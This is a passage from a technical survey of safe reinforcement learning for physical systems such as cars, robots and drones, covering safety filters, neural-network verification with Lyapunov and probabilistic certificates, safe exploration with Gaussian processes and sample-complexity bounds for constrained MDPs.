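To test the theorem, Oh and colleagues trained a simulated two-wheeled robot on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In Goal, it had to reach a target among four pillars inside a square wall. In Circle, it had to drive fast along a circle without crossing a wall. The robot received 72 measurements in Goal and 40 in Circle, far too many for a grid, so they used reinforcement learning to train a fallback policy and a network that estimates how safe a state is.

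They built two filters from these. The value-based filter relied on the network's estimate. The rollout-based filter used the backup check from the previous section. It simulated the fallback policy for up to 100 steps and required the robot to nearly stop.

Over five training runs per task, the rollout-based filter allowed no violations. The value-based filter allowed some, but fewer than occurred with CPO or an unfiltered SAC agent whose episodes ended at the first violation. The filtered agents' final returns matched or exceeded those of CPO and unfiltered SAC. On Circle, where high speed earns more reward but is dangerous, the agent with the rollout-based filter learned much faster than unfiltered SAC and reached a higher return. On Goal, the robot could often drive straight to the target without meeting an obstacle, so the filter had less effect on learning.

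These results support the theorem but cannot strictly confirm it, because neither filter was known to be perfect. The rollout-based filter was valid but may have blocked some safe actions, and the value-based filter was not valid. The counts cover only the task policy's training, which took 100,000 to 150,000 steps. The fallback policy had already trained for two million simulated steps. On a real robot, that earlier training would need its own protection or a good simulator.

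### Conservative and faulty filters

The proof by Oh and colleagues also holds for a conservative filter that uses a smaller control-invariant set, but it then guarantees only the best policy that stays inside that set. Suppose the car is travelling at its speed limit of 18 m/s and its backup policy brakes at 3 m/s² instead of 6. At 54 metres from the wall, the car has to start braking immediately and takes six seconds to stop at the wall. With the stronger backup, it can keep its speed for 1.5 seconds and then brake for three. The agent with the weaker backup therefore loses 1.5 seconds on every approach, however long it trains.

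The opposite error, accepting an unsafe action, removes the guarantee. Learning can make this error more frequent if the states where it occurs offer more reward, because the agent will return to them as its policy improves. An average error rate over random states is therefore a poor predictor of how often a trained agent will encounter the error.

### Removing the filter after training

Some policies in earlier sections failed once their filter was removed, and the car example shows why this can happen. With a projection filter, the car can approach the wall about as fast as is safely possible by proposing full throttle all the time, because the filter brakes at the last moment and stops it at the wall. This policy is close to optimal in the filtered environment, and the reward doesn't discourage it, but without the filter the car would crash on its first approach.

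Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, measured how often such dependence arises. "Run time assurance" is an engineering term for safety filters. The researchers trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft, using PPO and SAC, several types of filter and ten random starts per configuration. They then tested each policy 100 times with the filter and 100 times without. The table gives success rates for PPO agents trained with a filter that simulates a backup policy.

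| Task | Penalty for interventions | With filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | no | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | no | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | no | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | yes | 89% | 92% |

Agents came to depend on the filter in some configurations but not others, and even within a configuration this varied with the random start. A penalty made dependence less likely. With another filter, which checked a formula for the safe set, the penalty reduced interventions in two-dimensional docking from 242 to about one per episode. In tests without the filter, these agents docked successfully 89% of the time but still broke a speed limit 1.2 times per episode on average.

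Recording the executed action instead of the proposed one hurt PPO agents, consistent with Krasowski and colleagues' results. These agents kept the pendulum upright for all 200 steps with the filter, but for only 65 steps on average without it. In two-dimensional docking with the formula-based filter, they never docked.

Hamilton and colleagues also compared filters that switch to a backup controller with filters that make the smallest correction. Agents generally learned more efficiently with the backup controller. The researchers attribute this to the filter intervening later, which lets the agent control the spacecraft for longer and collect more varied experience. Overall, the policies that worked best without a filter were trained without one, with a penalty for violations. Training this way is an option only where violations during training do no harm.

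Their study tested claims that filters speed up learning by trying to replicate earlier comparisons. They found that some researchers had given the safe agents easier starting states or tuned only their own method. When they corrected for this, almost all the reported improvements disappeared. In their own experiments, PPO still learned from fewer samples with a filter, particularly with a penalty, while SAC benefited less.

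Other researchers accept the dependence and keep the filter. *Safety Filtering While Training* judges agents by their final performance with the filter switched on. The filter can also make better strategies possible. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), the agent also chose how long to wait before its next command, and the filter let it wait longer safely. Without the filter, it needed 1.27 to 1.84 times as many control steps per episode, and a reward designed to encourage stability did not make up for the difference.

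A hard guarantee requires the filter to stay in place, however rarely it intervenes, unless someone proves that the network itself never chooses an unsafe action.

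## Verifying the trained network itself

After training, a policy network is a fixed function, so engineers can try to prove before deployment that its actions will keep the system safe starting from any state in some region. If they succeed, the system needs no filter and uses no computing time on safety checks while it runs. The proof doesn't cover training, when the policy keeps changing and nothing prevents violations, so the approach suits agents that train in a simulator.

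A network can pass every test and still fail in situations that verification can find. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 250 agents to reach a target among obstacles on a small two-dimensional map and selected the five best. None of the five collided in 100 trials, but a verification program found situations in which each would hit a wall. In another measurement, their collision rates were 0.21% to 0.62%, too low for 100 trials to reveal reliably.

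### Certificates

Because a verifier cannot follow every possible run to its end, it checks a certificate, a function of the state that turns a condition on single steps into a guarantee for whole runs. The barrier function from an earlier section is one kind of certificate. When the policy is fixed, the barrier condition only has to hold for the action the policy takes in each state.

The other common kind is a Lyapunov function V. It is zero at a target state, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step under the policy π:

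V(*f*(*x*, π(*x*))) < V(*x*)

Suppose this holds in every state with V ≤ *c* except the target, where the system stays put. The system can then never leave that set, because leaving would require V to rise. If the set contains no forbidden state, the policy is safe from every starting point in it.

For example, suppose a robot moves along a line and must stay within 1 metre of a target. It sets its velocity *u* ten times a second, so its distance from the target changes from *x* to *x* + 0.1*u* at each step. Under the policy *u* = −*x*, the distance shrinks by 10% per step and V = *x*² falls by 19%. A robot that starts in the set V ≤ 1 therefore never leaves it, so it stays within 1 metre of the target.

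### Counterexample-guided training

For most machines nobody can guess V, so researchers train a second network to represent it. Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, trained V and the policy together. With later refinements, the procedure is as follows:

1. Start with a policy that roughly works, such as a standard linear controller.
2. Train both networks on sampled states to reduce a penalty for breaking the condition, such as max(0, V(next state) − V(current state) + δ), where δ is a small margin.
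3. Search for counterexamples, which are states where the condition fails.
4. Add them to the training data and retrain.
5. When the search finds no more, ask a verifier to prove that none exists anywhere in the region. If the verifier finds one, return to step 4.

Chang and colleagues ran a slow but rigorous solver in every round. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) describes a faster search that starts from many random states and moves each one in the direction that increases the violation. The verifier then has to run only once, at the end. The search can miss counterexamples, so finding none does not prove that none exist. The verifier may also run out of time before determining whether any exist.

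The decrease in V is hard to verify close to the target, where it shrinks towards zero, so researchers usually exclude a small neighbourhood. Li, Zhong and colleagues (*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, 2025) exclude a set of the form V ≤ *c*₁ and prove that the system enters this set and stays there. That is enough for safety, although the system may not settle exactly on the target.

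Older methods verified the condition in a whole box and then kept only the largest set V ≤ *c* that fitted inside. If the robot above moves in a plane, this set is a circle that covers 79% of the square. In six dimensions, the equivalent ball fills only 8% of the box. The 2024 method requires V to decrease only where it is below a chosen level, and separately checks that the next state stays in the box. In the robot example, it certifies the whole square.

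### Enclosing a network's outputs

To check any of these conditions, the verifier has to bound what a network can output over infinitely many states. Take the car 30 metres from the wall, holding each action for half a second. At 18 m/s it is safe only if it brakes at about 3.89 m/s² or more, and at lower speeds weaker braking is enough. Its policy here has two neurons. Each applies the function ReLU, which keeps a positive input and replaces a negative one with zero:

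*z*₁ = ReLU(*v* − 16)

*z*₂ = ReLU(*v* − 17)

*a* = −4 − *z*₁ + *z*₂

The verifier has to prove that *a* is at most −3.89 for every speed from 16 to 18 m/s. This holds because *a* falls from −4 at 16 m/s to −5 at 17 m/s and then stays there.

Interval bounds pass ranges through the network one layer at a time. Here *z*₁ lies between 0 and 2 and *z*₂ between 0 and 1, so the upper bound on *a* is −4 − 0 + 1 = −3, which is too high for the proof to succeed. The calculation combines the value of *z*₁ at 16 m/s with the value of *z*₂ at 18 m/s.

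Linear bounds avoid this by keeping each neuron's dependence on the speed. Over this range *z*₁ is exactly *v* − 16. The input *y* of the second neuron changes sign, so the verifier encloses the bend in ReLU under a straight line. For an input between *l* < 0 and *u* > 0, that line is

ReLU(*y*) ≤ *u*(*y* − *l*) / (*u* − *l*)

With *l* = −1 and *u* = 1, this gives *z*₂ ≤ (*v* − 16)/2. Therefore

*a* ≤ −4 − (*v* − 16) + (*v* − 16)/2 = −4 − (*v* − 16)/2 ≤ −4

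and the proof succeeds. According to Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, one such pass takes about as long as computing a gradient. Their tool, α,β-CROWN, applies it to the policy, the equations of motion and the certificate as one long formula.

If a bound is too loose, the verifier splits the region and bounds each part separately. In the example, even interval bounds work on the two halves. From 16 to 17 m/s, *z*₂ is zero, so *a* is at most −4. From 17 to 18 m/s, *z*₁ is at least 1 and *z*₂ is at most 1, so *a* is again at most −4.

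As with the grids in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Verifiers split only where they have to, and a graphics card can process tens of thousands of pieces at once. This makes larger problems feasible but doesn't remove the exponential growth. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) presents a faster splitting method for systems with disturbances but still lists the growth with dimension as unsolved.

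Alternatively, a verifier can represent each ReLU exactly, with a yes-or-no variable for whether its input is positive. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) first use interval bounds to find the neurons whose input never changes sign, which don't need a variable. In the car's policy, only *z*₂ would need one. In a larger network, if *k* neurons need variables, there can be up to 2^*k* cases to check.

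### How far verification reaches

Chang and colleagues worked with systems of two to six variables, using small networks for V and mostly linear policies. Their solver took about 760 times as long on a two-link balancing robot with four variables as on a pendulum with two. For that robot and a six-variable aircraft model, they relaxed the conditions slightly to avoid numerical problems. More seriously, Li and colleagues later found that the learned policy does not hold the system still at the target, so the proof of convergence is unsound.

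The table gives verification times for two newer methods, both based on α,β-CROWN. The first column of times is from the 2024 work, which models motion in discrete steps, and the second is from the 2025 work, which models it continuously.

| System | State variables | Discrete steps | Continuous time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 33 s | 4 s |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 39 s | 4 s |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 129 s | 21 h |
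| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | 1.1 h | 58 h |

The times in the columns are not directly comparable, because the networks and certified regions differ, and the 129 seconds are for networks trained by an earlier method. Verification is harder in continuous time because the condition multiplies the slope of V by the equations of motion, and linear bounds on products are loose. The 58-hour quadrotor run proved only that the drone never leaves one particular set. The 2024 method also verified, in 8.9 hours, a quadrotor that had to estimate its state from six lidar beams.

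Li and colleagues also trained a policy for a full quadrotor with twelve variables. More than a million simulated flights all reached the target, but a long gradient search could often find states that broke the Lyapunov condition. Because of these violations, this V cannot be used to prove that the drone won't crash, though they don't show that it would.

The most promising result in higher dimensions comes from Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, which uses a different certificate, a proof of contraction. Contraction means that any two nearby runs move closer together. The training loss includes the bounds for this proof, so a loss of zero or below certifies contraction. For a quadrotor with ten variables, training and certification together took under ten minutes. The check needed 1,024 extreme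 cases, whereas a direct method would have needed more than 10³⁰. However, contraction holds only while the runs stay in the certified region, and a safety guarantee would also require proof that they stay there, which the certificate does not provide.

Backup filters handle ten variables more easily than verifiers do, because a filter checks only the current state, while a verifier must cover all states in advance.

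### Certificates for random systems

If the disturbance is random, V may rise on an unlucky step even under a good policy. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, therefore require only that V falls on average. Their certificate, a reach-avoid supermartingale, concerns a policy that should bring the system to a target set without first entering an unsafe one. For a required probability *p*, it has to meet four conditions:

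- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 in every initial state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − *p*) in every unsafe state.
- Outside the target, wherever V is at most 1/(1 − *p*), its expected value falls by at least some fixed ε > 0 at each step.

With *p* = 0.9, V would have to grow from at most 1 to at least 10 before the system could enter an unsafe state. A gambler who starts with one coin, cannot go into debt and plays only fair or losing games has at most a 10% chance of ever holding ten coins. The same theorem applies to V:

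P(V ever reaches 1/(1 − *p*)) ≤ V(start) × (1 − *p*) ≤ 1 − *p*

Because V keeps falling on average, the system cannot wander forever either. From every initial state, it reaches the target safely with probability at least *p*, with no time limit. The guarantee ends once the system reaches the target. If the designer specifies no target, the same argument bounds the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. The method cannot certify *p* = 1 when there are unsafe states, because V would have to be infinite in those states.

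The program verifies the last condition by checking a stricter version of it at the points of a grid. Limits on how steeply the networks and the equations of motion can change ensure that the original condition also holds between those points. Using networks with two hidden layers of 128 neurons and a three-hour limit, Žikelić and colleagues certified probabilities of at least 93.3% for a simple two-variable system, 92.1% for a pendulum and 90.4% for a collision-avoidance task. The true probabilities may be higher, but a guarantee that allows a failure rate of up to 10% would be far too weak for a car. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) reports certificates for random systems with three to five variables, for which an earlier method found none.

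### Replacing the network with a decision tree

Engineers can also copy the policy into a form that is easier to verify. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, used decision trees, which choose an action through a series of simple comparisons. Their algorithm, VIPER, trains a tree to imitate the network's recorded actions, runs the tree, and records the action the network would have taken in each state the tree reached. It repeats this many times, giving the most weight to states where a wrong action would lose the most reward.

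In a simplified version of the game *Pong* with five state variables, a decision tree with 31 nodes played perfectly in tests, but a solver found a case where the ball started near the edge and the paddle swung back and forth and missed it. The researchers added one node to fix this, and the solver then proved that the tree never loses. Each check took less than five seconds. A neural network can rarely be repaired this directly, because nobody can tell which weights caused the error.

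The other results are more limited. A proof that a pole on a cart stays upright covered only ten time steps of a linear approximation. For a simulated running robot, the tree needed 9,757 nodes and earned 4% less reward than the network, and Bastani and colleagues did not report a safety proof for it. A proof about the tree does not apply to the network, so the guarantee holds only if the tree controls the machine.

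### Filtering only where the proof fails

When verification fails in part of the region, the result is still useful for the rest. Corsi and colleagues used such results to decide when to run a shield. Their program first divides the possible inputs into boxes and uses sampling to guess which are safe. A verifier then checks each box in the safe group and moves it to the unsafe group if it finds a counterexample. The program merges the unsafe boxes, about 60,000 per policy, into fewer, larger ones. During operation, the shield runs only when the current input is in one of the merged boxes.

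The full shield prevented all collisions and changed only 5% to 11% of the actions, but it made an episode 31 to 40 times slower to compute. With the verified map, the shield ran on 29% to 45% of the steps, and episodes were 13 to 22 times slower. Verification took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per policy on a computer cluster. In a second task, where a robot navigated by its own sensors, the researchers skipped the formal check to save time, so the guarantee for that task is only probabilistic.

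### When the policy changes

The main objection to verifying a network is that any change to its weights voids the proof. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) follows the usual order of finalizing the weights before verification starts. If a robot continues to learn, or a manufacturer releases an improved policy, the updated network has no guarantee until it is verified.

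A safety proof may still hold after a small change to the policy. Suppose further training changes the velocity that the robot on the line chooses by at most 1 m/s in any state. If the robot is within 1 metre of the target, its next distance is at most 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 1 metre, so it still cannot leave the safe set. It may no longer settle on the target, because V can now rise near it. To use this argument for a network, an engineer has to bound the difference between the old and new policies over the whole region, again by enclosing their outputs.

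After a larger change, the verifier has to run again. This is practical when it takes four seconds, but not when it takes 58 hours and a drone updates its policy every day. A proof may also not exist for the new policy. Žikelić and colleagues froze three briefly trained policies and searched for certificates, but found none. When they let each policy change along with its certificate, they obtained guarantees of 96.7% and 80.9% for two tasks, but still none for the pendulum. Engineers therefore usually have to train a policy with verification in mind.

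The objection is decisive for an agent that has to keep learning on the real machine, where a filter has an advantage because its proof holds for any policy. But the verified network can still serve as the backup policy. The new policy may act as long as the predicted next state satisfies V ≤ *c*, and the verified network takes over otherwise.

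## Guarantees when the dynamics must be learned

Filters and verifiers need a model of the system, or at least bounds on how it can behave. Sometimes neither is available, as when a robot carries an unfamiliar load or a car drives on an unknown surface. The agent must then learn the dynamics by acting, but it needs to know the dynamics to tell which actions are safe.

### Why an agent cannot certify its first action

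Suppose the car is 27 metres from the wall at 18 m/s, so it can stop only if it immediately brakes at the full 6 m/s². It has two pedals, a brake and an accelerator, and the agent has no information about which is which. Let *p* be the probability that its learning algorithm presses the left pedal first. The car crashes with probability *p* if the left pedal is the accelerator and 1 − *p* if the right one is. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. Pressing neither pedal doesn't help, because the car then coasts into the wall. This limit applies to every learning algorithm, because the data that could distinguish the pedals arrive only after the decision.

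*Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) describes the same problem for random exploration, where the agent must visit an undesirable state before it can label it as undesirable. This is acceptable if a failure does only limited damage. Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020), in *Learning to be safe, in finite time*, consider an agent that repeatedly chooses among several machines, some of them unsafe. The agent uses a statistical test to compare how well each machine's results fit a safe machine and an unsafe one, and discards a machine once the evidence against it is strong enough. It finds all the unsafe machines in a finite expected number of rounds, and the number of unsafe choices stays bounded. Faster detection makes the agent more likely to discard safe machines too. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021)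 extends the idea to Markov decision processes. The certainty in its title refers to what the agent eventually knows, and the agent still has to survive some unsafe actions while learning it.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents that are certain to approach optimal behaviour in every environment a computer could simulate. Such an agent can never stop exploring, because any untried course of action might lead to more reward. The paper proves that, unless the true environment offers nearly maximal reward forever, for any event the agent eventually either causes it or loses the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated. Much of the field avoids this result by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other, and so can recover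 from every mistake.

The theorem applies to agents that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance. An engineer building a self-driving car can rule out environments in which driving into a wall turns out well, so the result is less alarming for cars than the paper's title suggests. Cohen and colleagues also propose an agent that leaves its exploration to a mentor. In the long run, the agent performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never asks for help, but its exploration is only as safe as the mentor's choices.

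### What the agent has to know in advance

With a little prior knowledge, the agent can solve the pedal problem. Suppose the car is 60 metres from the wall at 18 m/s, and the agent knows that neither pedal can accelerate the car by more than 3 m/s². It presses one pedal for half a second. In the worst case, the car is then 50.6 metres from the wall at 19.5 m/s and needs 31.7 metres to stop. The agent now knows which pedal is the brake and still has enough room to stop.

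This solution relies on three kinds of knowledge:

- A safe starting set gives the agent room for a mistake, here the extra distance to the wall.
- A bound on the unknown part of the dynamics, here 3 m/s², limits how much harm a single trial can do.
- Smoothness means that similar situations have similar outcomes, so the pedal that braked at 18 m/s will also brake at 17.

A known backup policy can replace some of this knowledge. If the engineer has already tested the car's handbrake, the agent can try the pedals as long as the handbrake could still stop the car afterwards.

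*Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2019) gives an algorithm that uses such knowledge in systems without randomness. For each state and action, the algorithm keeps a list of every outcome that is still possible given what is known. An action is safe if every outcome on its list lies in the safe set. When the agent takes an action, the list for that state and action shrinks to the one outcome that occurred, which can make more states safe. The guarantee is hard if the initial knowledge is correct, because the lists contain every possible outcome, not just the likely ones.

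### Exploring with Gaussian processes

Real measurements are noisy, and a robot cannot try every state. Many methods therefore use a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. It treats the function's values at any finite set of inputs as jointly normally distributed. A covariance function *k*(*x*, *x*′) determines how closely the values at two inputs are related, and it is usually high for inputs that are close together. After some measurements, the model gives a mean μ(*x*) and a standard deviation σ(*x*) for every input. After a single measurement at *x*₁ with noise variance ν², for example,

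σ²(*x*) = *k*(*x*, *x*) − *k*(*x*, *x*₁)² / (*k*(*x*₁, *x*₁) + ν²)

If σ was 1 everywhere before a noiseless measurement at *x*₁, it falls to 0.44 at a nearby input whose correlation with *x*₁ is 0.9. At a distant input whose correlation is 0.1, it falls only to 0.995, so the agent learns almost nothing about that input.

Suppose the car has to find the highest speed from which it can stop within 30 metres on an unknown surface. It knows that 10 m/s is safe and that the stopping distance grows by at most *L* = 4 metres for each additional 1 m/s. It proceeds as follows:

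1. Compute a confidence interval μ(*x*) ± ασ(*x*) for the stopping distance at every speed *x*. Call the upper end *u*(*x*).
2. Certify each speed *x*′ for which some already certified speed *x* satisfies *u*(*x*) + *L*|*x*′ − *x*| ≤ 30.
3. Among the certified speeds that could help to certify new ones, test the speed with the widest interval. It usually lies near the edge of the certified region.
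4. Add the measurement, which narrows the intervals, and return to step 1. Stop when the remaining intervals are narrow enough.

The table shows a possible course. The agent does not know the true distances, which come from braking at 6 m/s².

| Speed tested | True stopping distance | Upper bound after the test | Certified up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 8.3 m | 10 m | 15 m/s |
| 15 m/s | 18.8 m | 20 m | 17.5 m/s |
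| 17.5 m/s | 25.5 m | 27 m | 18.25 m/s |
| 18.25 m/s | 27.8 m | 29 m | 18.5 m/s |

The steps become smaller as the car approaches the true limit of 19 m/s, and measurement error keeps it slightly below that limit.

Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced this kind of search in 2015 with an algorithm called SafeOpt. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) says such methods have succeeded in the real world but usually handle only a few parameters and ignore how one decision affects the next. In 2016 Matteo Turchetta and colleagues took the effect of earlier decisions into account for systems whose transitions are deterministic and known, but whose safe states are unknown. For example, a rover may have an accurate model of its own movement but no map of which slopes are too steep. It has to check that a new place is safe and that it can get there and back through safe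 places. Without checking the way back, it could drive into a crater that is safe but impossible to leave.

Felix Berkenkamp and colleagues extended the approach to unknown dynamics in 2017. They used a Lyapunov function, a certificate described in the previous section, and certified the region where its value decreases under every model within the confidence bounds. More data narrows the bounds and enlarges the region. However, according to Wendl and colleagues, the method divides the state space into a grid and requires a manual reset after every time step, which is hardly possible with a moving car.

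Krasowski and colleagues classify the last two methods as probabilistic, because unsafe actions sometimes go undetected. Normally distributed noise has no upper limit, so a series of lucky measurements can make a dangerous speed look safe. The number α controls this risk. Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use

α_j = √(2 ln(*n* *j*² π² / (6Δ)))

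for the *j*-th test, where *n* is the number of candidate settings and Δ is the permitted probability that any of the intervals is ever wrong. With 100 candidates and Δ = 5%, the interval extends 4.0 standard deviations to each side at the first test and 5.6 at the fiftieth. A single 95% interval would need only about two. The wider intervals make the guarantee cover the whole search rather than one test at a time.

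Δ does not include the risk that the assumptions are wrong. If the tyres suddenly lose their grip above 16 m/s, the stopping distance grows by more than 4 metres per m/s, and the car may hit the wall in the test at 17.5 m/s.

### The price of zero violation

Strictness also increases the amount of data an agent needs. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, calculated by how much for constrained Markov decision processes, which limit the expected cost. Their agent does not know the transition probabilities, but it can ask a simulator for a random next state from any state and action. With high probability, it has to find a policy whose expected reward is within ε of the best. In the relaxed version, the expected cost may exceed its limit by up to ε. In the strict version, it may not exceed the limit at all. Apart from constants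 and logarithms, the number of samples needed is

relaxed: *SA* / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

strict: *SA* / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²)

*S* and *A* are the numbers of states and actions, and ζ is the margin by which the safest policy stays within the limit. If the limit is 25 and the safest policy has an expected cost of 24, ζ is 1. The relaxed version needs no more data than a problem without a constraint. Vaswani and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better on the strict version in the worst case.

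The margin matters because the agent has only estimates of the cost, so it has to aim slightly below the true limit to be sure of meeting it. Lowering the limit by Δ can reduce the best achievable reward by up to Δ/((1 − γ)ζ). To lose no more than ε, the agent can lower the limit by at most ε(1 − γ)ζ, and its cost estimate has to be at least that accurate. Substituting this smaller error for ε in the relaxed formula gives the strict one.

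With γ = 0.99, strictness multiplies the number of samples by 100 if ζ is 10, by 10,000 if ζ is 1, and by a million if ζ is 0.1.

Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, study learning without a simulator. Their agent learns from episodes of *H* steps and cannot jump to a chosen state. It needs about *SAH*³/ε² episodes in the relaxed version and *SAH*⁵/(ε²ζ²) in the strict one. For a small problem with 100 states, 10 actions, 100 steps per episode, ε = 10 and ζ = 1, the formulas give ten million episodes for the relaxed version and 100 billion for the strict one. These are worst-case figures, and many systems are easier to learn. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) derives a bound for long-run averages that also grows with 1/ζ². With several constraints, *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for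 Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) tightens all of them, and ζ becomes the largest margin by which a single policy can satisfy every constraint at once.

In these results, "zero violation" means only that the expected cost of the final policy does not exceed the limit, so the cost of a single run still can. The final policy is also a mixture that picks one of many learned policies at random, and some of these may exceed the limit even on average. Liu and colleagues bound the total excess over all training episodes, not the excess in each one, and an episode below the limit can offset one above it.

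The formulas also do not extend to hard safety, which requires a cost limit of zero. No policy can have a cost below zero, so ζ is zero and the strict formula gives no finite number of samples.

### Starting from a cautious policy

Real robots cannot run billions of episodes, so practical methods start with more knowledge. SOOPER, a method by Wendl and colleagues, requires a backup policy that is already known to meet the cost limit, even if it earns little reward. SOOPER learns a model of the system and estimates the model's uncertainty. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the agent takes the action and then follows the backup policy. The estimate includes a penalty for states where the model is uncertain. If the total exceeds the limit, the backup policy takes over. With a limit of 25 and a cost so far of 10, the agent may take an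 action with an estimated future cost of 12, but not one with an estimate of 16.

The agent can try risky behaviour inside the learned model, where it does no damage. A simulated episode ends as soon as the backup policy would have to take over, and the agent receives a cautious estimate of the reward that the backup policy would earn. This encourages the agent to avoid triggering the backup policy when it can earn more without it.

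Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SOOPER keeps the expected discounted cost within the limit in every training episode. This guarantee is stronger than those of the algorithms in the previous subsection, but it still applies to an average over possible runs. The proof assumes normally distributed noise, known smoothness constants and a known bound on how complicated the dynamics are. In experiments on two benchmarks, SOOPER was safer and performed better than competing methods, and the researchers also tested it on real hardware.

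### Learning from recordings, then tuning two numbers

Provably Lifetime Safe RL (PLS), the method of Wachi and colleagues, avoids most of the dangerous exploration by learning from recorded episodes. It uses them to train a constrained decision transformer (CDT), a neural network that takes the system's history, a target reward and a target cost as inputs. This phase causes no new violations because the agent does not act.

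However, the network often misses its targets. When Wachi and colleagues set the cost target to the permitted limit, the actual mean cost exceeded the limit in two of nine simulated robot tasks, in one case by more than a factor of two. PLS therefore tunes the two targets. It starts with cautious targets, such as a cost of at most 5 when the limit is 20, and runs 20 episodes with each pair it tries. One Gaussian process predicts the actual cost from the targets and another predicts the reward. PLS first enlarges the set of certified targets as SafeOpt does, then searches this set for the pair that earns the most reward. On the real system, tuning two numbers takes far fewer trials than adjusting all the weights of a network.

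The safety theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − Δ, the expected total cost per episode is within the limit for every pair of targets that PLS tries.

Wachi and colleagues compared PLS with six other methods that learn from recordings. PLS was the only one whose mean cost met the limit of 20 in all nine tasks, and it had the highest reward among the safe methods in seven. The table compares PLS with the untuned network on four tasks. Costs are multiples of the limit, and rewards are relative to the lowest and highest in the recordings.

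| Task | Untuned CDT: cost | Untuned CDT: reward | PLS: cost | PLS: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, circle | 2.23 | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| Drone, circle | 1.12 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Four-legged robot, run | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| One-legged robot, speed limit | 0.12 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.83 |

Tuning brought the cost from above the limit to below it in the first two tasks. In the last task, the cost had been lower than necessary, and tuning raised it, still within the limit, which increased the reward.

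These are good results for so few adjustments, but the proof does not cover the experiments. The theorem requires a smoothness constant *L* that limits how fast the cost can change with the targets. The researchers set *L* to zero in the experiments, which would be correct only if the targets had no effect on the cost. They also acknowledge that a few unsafe deployments may occur during tuning, because the guarantee is probabilistic and the Gaussian process may be inaccurate. PLS finds nearly the best targets for the network it has, but a different network might perform better.

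### Invariant sets from data

*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) estimates a safe set from recorded transitions. This set identifies the states a filter should avoid, which a limit on expected cost does not. From every state in the set, some policy must keep the system inside for *N* steps with probability at least 1 − ε. The method certifies this property with confidence η. Here ε bounds the probability that random transitions take the system out of the set within *N* steps, and 1 − η bounds the probability that unrepresentative data led the method to certify a set without this property.

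The method assumes a linear MDP. The engineer supplies a list of features φ(*x*, *u*), which are functions of the state *x* and the action *u*, and the transition probabilities must be weighted sums of these features with unknown weights. The probability of remaining safe after an action is then also a weighted sum, θ·φ(*x*, *u*), and the program can estimate θ by least squares. The calculation resembles backward elimination:

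1. Start with all permitted states as the candidate set.
2. Work backwards from step *N*. For each state and action, calculate the estimated probability of staying in the set and subtract a margin that is larger where data are scarce. Keep the value for the best action.
3. Delete the states whose final value is below 1 − ε, and repeat step 2 with the smaller set until nothing changes.
4. Check the resulting set once with new data.

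The last step is necessary because the program chose the set by how safe it looked in the first data, so reusing those data would overestimate its safety. If the set passes, a shield allows only actions whose cautious estimate is at least 1 − ε.

The guarantee's usefulness depends on *N*. With *N* = 1, it limits only the risk of each step, so the risk over a whole run can be much higher, as with the threshold shields described earlier.

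Hashimoto and colleagues tested the shield on a modified version of MountainCar, a simulated task in which a weak car must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. The car must not go too far in either direction or exceed a speed limit. They trained agents with two learning algorithms, each from 30 random starts, and counted the runs with no unsafe steps in 4,000 training steps.

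| Algorithm | Fully safe runs without shield | Fully safe runs with shield | Runs reaching the goal without shield | Runs reaching the goal with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| SARSA | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

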